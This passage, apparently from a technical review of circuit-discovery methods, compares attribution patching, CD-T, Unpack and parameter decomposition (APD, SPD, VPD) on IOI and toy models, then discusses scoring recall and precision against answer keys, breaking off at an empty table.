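A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large, as it did on Pythia-410M. On factual recall, even the five-step version leaves most of the error uncorrected. So the correction works very well for IOI, but that doesn't reliably predict how well it will work on other tasks.

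Such an error can leave a high-ranking head out of a circuit. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small ranks 7th of the 144 heads on IOI by true patching effect, with a score of 0.765. Attribution patching (the first-order estimate applied to whole heads) gives it 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The full IOI circuit has 26 heads, so a researcher who took the top 26 would miss head 4.11 by one place. The one-step correction raises its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

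Zhang and Wang report that the corrected ranking recovers all of the top 20 heads, compared with 95% for attribution patching. The "ground truth" is activation patching's ranking, so the figures measure how well methods that need less compute reproduce that ranking, not recall on the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced. A head that activation patching misses would not lower either figure.

The gain is also narrow. Attribution patching finds 93% of the top 15 heads, 95% of the top 20 and 96% of the top 26, missing exactly one head each time. Given its two ranks, that head must be 4.11. The correction barely changes the overall ranking. The corrected ranking's Kendall correlation with the true ranking (1 would be a perfect match) is 0.567, compared with 0.568 before. On Greater-Than, the uncorrected ranking has more errors, and the correction is less successful at fixing them. The five-step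 version raises agreement on the top five heads from 70% to 83%, but on the top 20 only from 49% to 54%.

Still, losing 4.11 matters because it is one of only two previous-token heads that Wang and colleagues list. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head and suggest that its duplicate detection explains the poor estimate, but that label appears to be a mistake. Cao and colleagues chose 4.11 to illustrate previous-token heads because it had the strongest attention pattern of that kind, and when they edited the relevant pieces of its weights, its attention to previous tokens weakened at many positions. The error more likely comes from the long route between 4.11 and the output. The head's signal has to pass through the induction heads, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, each of which can add curvature.

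Zhang and Wang also call head 9.9 a negative name mover and 10.7 a name mover, reversing the original classification. For 9.9, independent evidence favours the original. *InversionView* (2024) infers what an activation encodes by finding other inputs that produce nearly the same activation. For 9.9 at the final "to", these inputs all had the same indirect object, so the head carries the name that the model should output. None of these labels affects the rankings, which depend only on the size of the effects.

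Researchers can use a reliability score to choose which heads to correct. The score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, and a score above the suggested cutoff of 0.3 flags the estimate as unreliable. Head 4.11 scores 1.32. The score is a rough filter. On Pythia-410M, the cutoff caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two thirds of the flags were false alarms.

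A follow-up uses real patches to find the errors. In a GPT-2 example, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and that the same components tended to be wrong in the same direction on every prompt. Their method has two versions:

- **One prompt.** Patch a small sample of components exactly, then shift all the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In larger models, this cut the error by up to 26% compared with spending the same compute on patching the components with the largest estimates.
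- **Many prompts.** Learn each component's usual error from a few prompts and subtract it on the others. This cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%, compared with no correction.

The second version looks better suited to circuit discovery, which normally averages over many prompts. It should help most with a head like 4.11, if that head's error recurs across prompts.

### Learned masks and contextual decomposition

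Patching and its approximations score components or edges separately, while a learned mask selects a whole set at once. In Subnetwork Probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted for circuit discovery, each component gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its original and corrupted activations. Training adjusts all these numbers together to keep the predictions close to the full model's while retaining as few components as possible. Each number is then rounded to 0 or 1. Edge pruning does the same with a separate mask for every edge. IBCircuit, a more recent method, limits how much information passes through each component instead of swapping in another activation, so it needs no corrupted prompts.

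Training may find a combination of parts that can do the task even though the model doesn't do it that way. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running their methods on networks whose trained weights they had reset. All the methods matched the trained network better than the reset one, as they should. But Subnetwork Probing also made some progress on the reset network, especially when the replacement activations were zeros. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that it is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

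Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) uses neither gradients nor training. To score a head, Hsu and colleagues split its activation into a relevant part β, usually its deviation from the head's average activation, and an irrelevant part γ, the average itself, then carry both forward through the network. At a linear layer *W*, the parts become *W*β and *W*γ, and CD-T divides any constant term between them in proportion. In an attention head, only the product of a relevant query and a relevant key counts as relevant, and mixed products count as irrelevant. The relevant part that reaches the output is the head's score. The two parts add up exactly to the real activation at each step, but the treatment of mixed products is a convention, and another choice would give different scores.

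On IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, CD-T scored an average ROC AUC of 97% against the hand-traced circuits, so a randomly chosen head from the circuit outranked a randomly chosen head from outside it about 97% of the time. CD-T took seconds, whereas ACDC often took hours. The experiment ranked only attention heads, or attention heads at particular positions. It left out MLPs, and this omission turned out to matter.

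### Six algorithms on the IOI circuit

In July 2026, Seth and colleagues used their CircuitKIT library to run six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small under the same conditions. Each algorithm used 256 prompts for discovery and another 256 for evaluation, and ranked 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 MLPs). Seth and colleagues then compared each algorithm's top 15 components with an answer key of 15 heads drawn from Wang and colleagues' classes of heads.

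The Jaccard overlap in the table is the number of components in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Each of the two faithfulness scores is 1 when the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. For the first score, Seth and colleagues push all activations outside the circuit toward their corrupted values, and for the second they set those activations to zero. The times include evaluation.

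| Algorithm | Key heads in top 15 | Recall | Jaccard | Faithfulness (corrupted) | Faithfulness (zero) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 140 s |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 63 s |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 3,322 s |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 25 s |

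Both lists have 15 entries, so precision equals recall in every row. The gradient methods clearly did best. They mostly picked name movers and S-inhibition heads in the middle and late layers, and used one of their 15 places for the first MLP. The more elaborate gradient paths made little difference. EAP-GP found one more head than plain EAP in a single run. When Seth and colleagues repeated EAP-IG on fresh samples of prompts, the circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.80, so a gap of one head could easily be chance.

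Even the gradient methods missed a third or more of the key. Errors like the one on 4.11 may explain part of this. *S^3martCirc* offers another explanation. Its own discovery method recovered more of the IOI circuit than most of its rivals but still diverged from the hand-traced version. Wang and colleagues used careful interventions on isolated heads to establish what each one can do, whereas an automated score averages a head's main contribution over many prompts. Interventions can therefore identify a head with a real but small role even if its automated score is low.

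CD-T's zero is harder to interpret. Twelve of its 15 picks were MLPs, and the key contains no MLPs, so its recall could not have been higher than 3 out of 15. The MLP picks may still be right, since GPT-2 small fails at IOI when all the MLPs after the first are ablated together. But MLPs don't fully explain the zero, because the other three picks were heads and none of them was in the key either. This is surprising, since CD-T separated circuit heads from other heads so well in Hsu and colleagues' tests. Seth and colleagues wrote their own implementation, and the two versions may start from different splits into relevant and irrelevant parts.

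Seth and colleagues measured faithfulness on a circuit several times larger than the 15 components they compared with the key. Some of the key's heads may well be in the rest of that circuit, so the evidence doesn't quite support their conclusion that CD-T found a faithful circuit sharing no heads with the key.

ACDC's poor result comes mostly from the format of the test. ACDC returns a set of edges whose size depends on the threshold, and Seth and colleagues had to convert this set into a ranking of 15 components. The conversion filled most of the places with every head in layer 10. In 2023, when ACDC could return a circuit of any size, every head in its main IOI result belonged to the published circuit. Its running time is a fairer criticism, since ACDC took 55 minutes and EAP took about one minute.

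The choice of the 15-head key affects the scores, which would be different against the full list of 26 heads. Seth and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on IOI in five larger models, up to the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2, and found circuits about as stable as those in GPT-2 small. They could not report recall for these five because no model other than GPT-2 small has a comparable key.

### Tracing connections in one forward pass

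All the recall figures above concern which heads matter. The IOI circuit also specifies how the heads connect, and Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, recovered those connections without patching anything. Their method, Unpack, runs a prompt once and holds every attention weight and every MLP neuron's activation at the value it had in that run. Each component's output is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier components, which makes it possible to trace the output backwards:

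1. Give each component credit for what it adds directly to the logit difference.
2. Divide a head's credit among the tokens it attended to, according to how much each contributed to the head's output.
3. Divide each token's share equally between the head's queries, keys and values, and pass it on to the earlier components that supplied them.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

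The trace can also start at a head instead of the output, and it then ranks the components that feed that head through its queries, keys or values. Chen and colleagues did this for the IOI heads on 100 prompts and looked for the three connections that Wang and colleagues had established by path patching. Two classes of heads take part in the second connection, so it has two rows:

| Connection | Median rank of the expected heads | How often they appeared |
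|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads → name movers' queries | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token heads → S-inhibition heads' values | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads → S-inhibition heads' values | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads → induction heads' keys | 3 | 98% |

The method also correctly linked the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries rather than their keys, a distinction that a plain ranking of heads cannot make. These heads ranked first among the sources of the queries, but only 10th among the sources of the keys.

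This is a good result, but it confirms a known circuit more than it discovers one. Chen and colleagues started each trace at a head whose role Wang and colleagues had already worked out. They also excluded all layer 0 heads from the ranking. Two of the three duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are in that layer, so the second row of the table can only refer to head 3.0. When they included layer 0, some ranks got worse.

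Unpack gives components in layer 0 a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not a name repeats. It measures how much a component contributed to what the model computed, and a component can contribute a lot without affecting the answer. To tell which contributions mattered to the answer, Chen and colleagues still needed a contrast, so they ran the same traces on sentences with three different names. The expected heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while those in layer 0 hardly changed. In layers 7 and 8 the drop was only about 15 points, and some heads outside the claimed connections fell by as much as 19, so the check separates expected heads from others less clearly there. For Greater-Than they had no matching prompt without the task, so they could not run the check.

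## How whole-network decomposition works and what it recovers on toy models

Targeted methods take a network's heads, MLPs and edges as given, whereas parameter decomposition learns the network's parts from its weights. It recovers these parts almost perfectly on toy models, where researchers mostly know what the correct parts are. On a small language model, about 205 parts per token reproduce the model's predictions fairly well, but an optimiser can still find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal destroys the output.

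### Writing a matrix as a sum of pieces

Each piece is a rank-one matrix *uv*ᵀ, which reads one direction *v* and writes one direction *u*. A weight matrix *W* is the sum of its pieces and a remainder Δ, which holds whatever the pieces fail to reproduce:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. The textbook method, singular value decomposition, uses as few pieces as possible, which is a problem when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues built a toy model of this situation in 2022. A small version squeezes five input features through two dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

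output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *W* has two rows and five columns, and each column represents one feature as a direction. Few features are present at a time, so most inputs use only one or two columns of *W*. The natural parts are therefore five matrices, each with one column of *W* and zeros everywhere else. Braun and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition cannot find these parts, because it returns at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

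Bushnaq and colleagues use four aims to choose among the possible splits:

- Together with the remainder, the pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Any subset that contains the needed pieces gives the same output as the full network.
- Each piece is as simple as possible. Without this aim, the whole network would qualify as a single piece.

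Requiring every such subset to work is much stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so a circuit could leave both out and still look faithful. Ablating only one shifts the logit by 5, so under the stricter rule both pieces count as important.

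The rule also prevents the decomposition from being a lookup table. For every training input, one could invent a piece that produces the right output on that input and label it the only important piece there. One more piece could then make the total equal *W*. This decomposition would add up to the weights and use a single piece per input, but it would have no relation to how the network works. It fails when some of the other pieces stay switched on, because they interfere with the output.

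### Attribution-based decomposition

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. It had three of the four aims and lacked the rule about subsets. Each APD component contains a number for every weight in the network, so a single component can spread over several layers. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output.
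2. Add up the *k* components with the highest estimates and run the network again with only those.
3. Adjust the components so that the second run matches the first, all the components together sum to the original weights, and each component has a low rank.

APD works on small examples but has three weaknesses. A hundred components take up a hundred times as much memory as the network. The researcher has to choose *k* beforehand, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real network uses at once, and the results are good only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients give only a first-order estimate of importance, the same kind of estimate that ranks head 4.11 too low on IOI. Such an error does more harm in APD than in a ranking, because training then adjusts the wrong components.

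### Causal importance and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed all three problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025). Their method, SPD, restricts each piece to a single matrix and to rank one. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a piece then takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. They call these pieces subcomponents because a complete mechanism may need several of them from different matrices.

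SPD also replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed *k* with a trained predictor, the causal importance function, which is a very small network for each subcomponent. Each network takes one number, how far the current input points along *v*, and returns the subcomponent's causal importance *g*, between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means that ablating the subcomponent by any amount leaves the output unchanged, and an importance of 1 means that ablating it even slightly changes the output.

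To test these predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask *m*, using a random number *r* between 0 and 1:

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

A subcomponent's causal importance, *g*, is the lowest value its mask can take during training. For a subcomponent with *g* = 0.3, the mask is 0.3 when *r* is 0, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 when *r* is 0.5, and 1 when *r* is 1. The mask always lies between 0.3 and 1, so if the subcomponent would normally write 10 units along *u*, it writes between 3 and 10. With *g* = 0 the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and with *g* = 1 it is always 1.

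SPD draws a mask for every subcomponent, runs the network with the masked weights and compares the result with the original:

reconstruction loss = mismatch between the original output and the output with masked weights

For language models the mismatch is a KL divergence. On its own, this loss would let the predictor set every *g* to 1 and ablate nothing, so SPD adds a penalty:

minimality loss = sum of *g*^*p* over all subcomponents

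The penalty pushes every subcomponent's importance down, and the reconstruction loss pushes it back up if turning that subcomponent down damages the output. The exponent *p* determines how strongly intermediate importances are penalized. At *p* = 2, an importance of 0.3 adds only 0.09 to the penalty, but at *p* = 0.4 it adds 0.62, which is much closer to the 1 added by a fully important subcomponent. The later language-model work starts training at *p* = 2, where the problem is easier, and gradually lowers *p* to 0.4, where the penalty is closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance.

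The penalty applies to the importances rather than the weights, so it doesn't shrink the subcomponents. APD's simplicity penalty did shrink its components.

### Adversarial masks

Random masks test what happens on average. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried them on language models, the reconstruction loss looked acceptable, but particular combinations of masks did far more damage than random ones. Their adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from May 2026, therefore trains on both random and adversarial masks. For the adversarial masks, an optimiser chooses the values of *r* that make the reconstruction loss as large as it can, within the range from *g* to 1. Training then adapts the subcomponents and importances to those masks too.

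Finding the worst masks from scratch at every training step would take too long, so VPD keeps one set of adversarial values throughout training and improves it by three small steps at each training step. For evaluation, the researchers start from scratch on every batch and take more steps, in case the decomposition has only learned to defeat the training adversary. They also use the same *r* for each subcomponent across the whole evaluation batch, which limits the evaluation adversary to faults that recur across inputs.

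They limit the adversary because complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms still add a little noise to the output. If there were 10,000 of them, half adding 0.01 and half subtracting 0.01, their contributions would normally cancel. An adversary that removed all the negative ones would leave a total of 50, even though all the mechanisms were inactive on that input.

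VPD's other main change concerns simplicity. A rank-one matrix can still contain two unrelated mechanisms, for example one that operates when the input points along *v* and another when it points the opposite way. The minimality loss gives no reason to separate them, so VPD adds a penalty that rises slightly faster than the frequency of use. For a subcomponent that is fully important on *n* of *N* tokens, it is:

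frequency penalty = (*n*/*N*) × log₂(1 + *n*)

In a batch of 1,000 tokens, one subcomponent that matters on 500 tokens receives a penalty of 4.48. Two subcomponents that matter on 250 tokens each receive a combined penalty of 3.99, so splitting lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the penalty formula largely by experiment and do not claim that it is the best measure of simplicity.

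| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | June 2025 | May 2026 |
| Size of a piece | Every weight in the network | Rank one, in one matrix | Rank one, in one matrix |
| How it picks the important pieces | Gradients and a fixed *k* | Trained function of each piece's own input | Trained transformer with access to activations throughout the network |
| Ablation during training | Everything outside the top *k* | Random amounts | Random and adversarial amounts |
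| Networks in the paper | Toy models with up to two MLPs | Toy models with up to three MLPs | Four-layer language model |

VPD also formalises the remainder, Δ, by fixing its causal importance at zero, which lets the adversary switch it on or off. If the network's performance depended on anything in Δ, switching it off would raise the loss. A separate penalty keeps Δ small.

### Recovery on the toy models

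The toy model of superposition gives a clean test because each true part is one column of *W*. For every column, Braun and colleagues found the learned component that pointed most nearly the same way. They then calculated the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match exactly, and the average ratio of lengths, which is 1 when the component is the right size. SPD's authors used the same two measures:

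| Toy model | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

Both methods found every direction, but APD's components were 6% to 11% too short. APD was also brittle in the smallest model, where the five features interfere with each other a lot, and needed an adjustment that didn't help elsewhere.

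The direction score is a form of recall, so extra components would not lower it. Precision depends on what else the method returned. In the smallest model, SPD had 20 subcomponents available. Five matched the five columns and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing, so precision was also nearly perfect.

The models in the last two rows have an extra matrix in the middle that copies its input unchanged, to test whether a method produces parts that the model doesn't have. In the smaller model, this matrix has rank two, so two subcomponents are enough, but a method that only minimizes the number of parts used at a time could score better by creating one for each feature. SPD found two subcomponents in this matrix and seven in the whole network. APD failed on this model.

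A harder toy model has to compute *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each function uses several neurons and shares them with other functions. APD learned a component for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues tested the components by ablating half of all of them at random. The output barely changed as long as the components for the current inputs were kept, except in some cases where a component also computed part of another function.

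SPD also found the 100 functions in the matrix that feeds the neurons, with closer matches than APD. The two methods gave different results for the matrix that carries the neurons' results back out. APD split it into about 100 parts, one per function, while SPD returned 50 subcomponents that all switch on together and so amount to one large part. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poor choice of *k*.

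The researchers may well be correct, but they did not know beforehand which answer to expect, so this half of the model is weak evidence of recovery. SPD's answer also depends on the size of the minimality penalty. If the penalty is too large, SPD too splits the output matrix into roughly one piece per function. The reconstruction loss rises when this happens, which would at least give a warning in a network with no known answer.

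The remaining toy models do the same task with the neurons spread over several layers. APD worked on two layers, though more of its components mixed two functions. SPD worked on both two and three layers, and in the three-layer model it separated 102 functions spread over 51 neurons. Results for these deeper models varied with the random seed (the random numbers that training starts from).

In all the SPD tests, the researchers also knew which subcomponents belonged together, so they could group them by eye. Grouping them in a real network requires an automatic method. VPD's clustering algorithm groups subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens, but its developers seldom used it because the individual subcomponents were usually already interpretable.

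### A two-layer induction model

None of these toy models has attention. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Its task resembles one step of the IOI circuit. In a sequence of 64 tokens, a marker *s* appears at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token *m* that followed the first *s*. This takes two steps:

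- In layer 1, the position of *m* attends to the first *s* and records that it comes right after it.
- In layer 2, the final *s* attends to *m* and copies it to the output.

SPD's original causal importance function doesn't suit this task because it calculates importance separately at each position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it could give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, even though the second is more relevant to "manager". Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer to the function so that the importance calculated at one position could depend on the other tokens.

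They allowed 100 subcomponents per matrix. The table shows how many were active on average at each position, and how many different ones the model used in total:

| Matrix | First *s* | *m* | Final *s* | Random position | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Layer 1 key | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Layer 1 value | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 query | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
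| Layer 2 key | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 value | 0 | 5.05 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

This almost exactly matches the expected mechanism. In layer 1, the query is active at *m*, and the key and value are active at the first *s*. In layer 2, the query is active at the final *s*, and the key and value are active at *m*. The only notable stray activity is in the layer 1 key subcomponent, which is active at about 18% of random positions.

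Christensen and Smith also found that that key lines up each token with the position after it, which lets *m* find the token just before it. When they removed the position information from *m* before it reached the query matrix, *m*'s attention to the first *s* fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

The layer 2 value matrix needs more subcomponents, probably because it has to carry the identity of *m*, which can be any of 128 tokens. The known answer specifies only which matrices matter at which positions, not how many subcomponents the value matrix should have, so there is no way to check whether 11 is right.

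With only the important subcomponents on, the decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, but its internal steps did not all match. The KL divergence between the two models' attention patterns was 0.385 in layer 1, compared with 0.002 in layer 2. Christensen and Smith trained the decomposition only on the final prediction, so attention at positions that don't affect it may have drifted.

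The same paper describes a related problem in GPT-2 small, which the authors decomposed using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. These sentences use a small part of the network, leaving many weights unused. Training the decomposition can write a new shortcut into the subcomponents for those weights, with other subcomponents cancelling it in the total, and then mark the original mechanism as unimportant. The subcomponents still sum to the model's weights, but the ones marked important describe the shortcut instead of the mechanism the model uses.

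To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random selection of layers at each step, so that a shortcut could not depend on the other layers also being replaced. They ended up with 96 active subcomponents, and suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. VPD also masks random selections of matrices during training, and its much larger dataset makes shortcuts less likely.

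### VPD on a language model

For the main VPD experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They traced parts of a few circuits by hand using the decomposition, so the experiment has no independently identified circuits to compare against and cannot measure recall or precision. It measures how few subcomponents are enough and how well they reproduce the model.

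The decomposition takes a lot of compute for such a small model. Based on its listed dimensions, the transformer that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses. Training used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the language model was trained on.

| Layer | Subcomponents available | Alive | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
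| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent counts as alive if its average causal importance is above one in a million, and as used on a given token if its importance on that token is above zero. By these definitions, the model uses about 2% of its live subcomponents on a typical token. Layer 1's 768-by-768 query matrix has only 15 live subcomponents.

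The 205 subcomponents have to reproduce all the model's output probabilities at every position in the text. Finding the subcomponents behind a single prediction, as a targeted search would, requires another round of pruning.

The researchers tested how much of the model the decomposition captures by removing the remainder Δ and running the model under several kinds of mask. They report the loss on new text, where lower is better. They also convert each loss into training compute by finding the point in the original model's training when it had the same loss.

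| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks between *g* and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with *g* above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by its *g* | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with *g* above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

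Together, the subcomponents perform nearly as well as the original weights. Keeping only the ones in use raises the loss by 0.23, so the model assigns about a fifth less probability to the correct next token on average. This increase is fairly small given that 98% of the live subcomponents are discarded, but the resulting model performs only as well as one 12% of the way through training. It probably lacks many small refinements.

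Random masks do better than keeping only the used subcomponents because they leave the others partly on. Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved the "only those" rows by training directly on the masks used there. They chose not to because a decomposition can score well on those rows by cheating, as the lookup table does.

The adversarial test went worse. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model after different numbers of optimisation steps:

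| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero, which deletes the whole network apart from its embeddings, gives a divergence of about 67. The damage after 160 steps is more than a third of that. The adversary can fully remove only subcomponents to which the decomposition assigns an importance of zero, so removing any combination of them should have been harmless.

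How serious this is depends on which combinations the adversary found. Some of the damage may come from harmless superposition noise, which a strong enough adversary can always exploit, although sharing one set of masks across the batch should limit that. The rest of the damage means that the importances are wrong and that the 205 subcomponents leave out some that the model needs. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how robust a good decomposition should be, but they expect that a much more robust one is possible.

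### Transcoders

Transcoders, the main alternative to parameter decomposition, start from activations. A transcoder replaces an MLP. It takes in the same activations and learns to produce the same output, using many more neurons (called latents), only a few of which are active at a time. Like a subcomponent, each latent reads one direction and writes another, or, in a cross-layer transcoder, writes to several later layers. But a transcoder has its own weights, which don't need to add up to the MLP's, so it can produce the right output by a different computation. It also doesn't decompose attention, whereas VPD decomposes attention and MLP matrices in the same way.

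Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of their model with transcoders or with VPD's important subcomponents. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less under all three ways of counting the parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output, as is usual. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better. With original activations as input, one set of these transcoders, with 16 active latents per layer, raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. However, such transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. When each one received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the increase was between 2.9 and 3.5, while VPD's stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test. So VPD seems more dependable than transcoders, but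 not more accurate for the same number of active parts.

### What "exhaustive" means here

Parameter decomposition is exhaustive in the sense that each matrix it splits exactly equals the sum of its subcomponents and a remainder. A researcher's poor choice of prompt can't exclude a head or MLP from the start. VPD split all the attention and MLP matrices but not the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and the final vectors into logits. The embeddings hold about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters, so VPD decomposed less than half of the parameters.

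The subcomponents can also add up to the weights without the method finding the right parts for a particular task. A mechanism can be among the subcomponents and still have a causal importance of zero on an input where the model relies on it, so a circuit read off from the importances would omit it. The loss of 2.94 and the adversarial results both suggest that this happens.

The decomposition is especially likely to miss rare mechanisms. A subcomponent that matters on fewer than one in a million tokens is not counted as alive, and giving a rare mechanism its own subcomponent does little to lower the training loss. Some of the weights also have to stay in the remainder, because VPD gave each query and key matrix 512 subcomponents and a full-rank matrix of that size requires 768. Removing the remainder raised the loss by only 0.01, so it probably contains little that matters on ordinary text.

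The number of live subcomponents does not depend much on how many are available. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many, and each run used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. VPD therefore doesn't seem to be short of subcomponents. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents, partly by splitting broad features into narrower ones.

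Runs with different random seeds agreed less well. The researchers matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run and found an average cosine similarity of 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained subcomponents score 0.01. The read directions alone averaged 0.52 and the write directions 0.48. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, and the cross-layer kind scored 0.61.

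Those scores are far above chance but well below the near-perfect matches on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, so two runs could differ and both be right. That would make it hard to define an answer key of individual subcomponents, because a correct subcomponent from one run might have no counterpart in the next.

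## Scoring recall and precision against an answer key

Recall and precision depend on the answer key and the unit of counting as well as on the method. In the CircuitKIT comparison, edge attribution patching (EAP) found 60% of a 15-head key for IOI. The same picks would cover 35% to 54% of the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues published. Scoring a decomposition also requires deciding which head each subcomponent belongs to.

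### Discovery as classification

Scoring treats discovery as a yes-or-no classification. Each component is either in the key or outside it, and the method either picks it or leaves it. Seth and colleagues took EAP's top 15 of 156 components, compared them with a key of 15 heads, and reported a recall of 0.600 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.429. If *h* of the picks are in the key, both figures give the same count:

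- recall = *h*/15 = 0.600, so *h* = 9
- Jaccard = *h*/(15 + 15 − *h*) = 9/21 = 0.429

Of the other six picks, one is the first MLP and five are heads outside the key. All 156 components then fall into four groups:

| | In the key | Outside the key |
|---|---|---|
| Picked | 9 | 6 |
| Not picked | 6 | 135 |

Accuracy is the share of components on which the method and the key agree, here (9 + 135)/156, or 92%. This is only slightly above the 90% that a method would score by picking nothing, since 141 of the 156 components are outside the key. CD-T found none of the 15 heads and still has an accuracy of 81%.

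Accuracy is even less informative for edges. Conmy and colleagues' edge version of the IOI key contains 1,041 of the model's 32,923 edges, so an empty circuit is 97% accurate. Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither counts components the method correctly left out.

### ROC curves

Precision and recall both change with the number of components a method returns. To compare methods without settling on one cut-off, Conmy and colleagues used ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curves, which plot the true-positive rate (recall) against the false-positive rate, the share of components outside the key that the method includes. For EAP's 15 picks, the true-positive rate is 60% and the false-positive rate is 6/141, or 4%.

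Conmy and colleagues drew ACDC's curve as follows:

1. Mark every edge in the model as inside or outside the key.
2. Run ACDC at many values of its threshold τ, which gives a different circuit each time.
3. Plot each circuit as a point, and discard any point that another one beats on both rates.
4. Join the remaining points with steps that assume the worst between them, and measure the area under the curve (AUC).

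An area of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The pessimistic steps can lower a method's area just because the researchers tried few thresholds.

A good ROC curve can also hide poor precision when nearly all edges are outside the answer key. Suppose a method finds half of the 1,041 IOI edges at a false-positive rate of 5%. That point is far above the chance line, but 5% of the 31,882 other edges is about 1,594 false positives, compared with about 520 correct edges, so about three quarters of the edges it finds are wrong. Plotting precision against recall would show this.

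The area also depends on settings that have little to do with which algorithm is better. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC and Subnetwork Probing with Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), an older method that amounts to attribution patching with the signs removed. These are their areas for IOI, using activations from a corrupted prompt:

| Method | Edges, KL divergence | Components, KL divergence | Edges, logit difference | Components, logit difference |
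|---|---|---|---|---|
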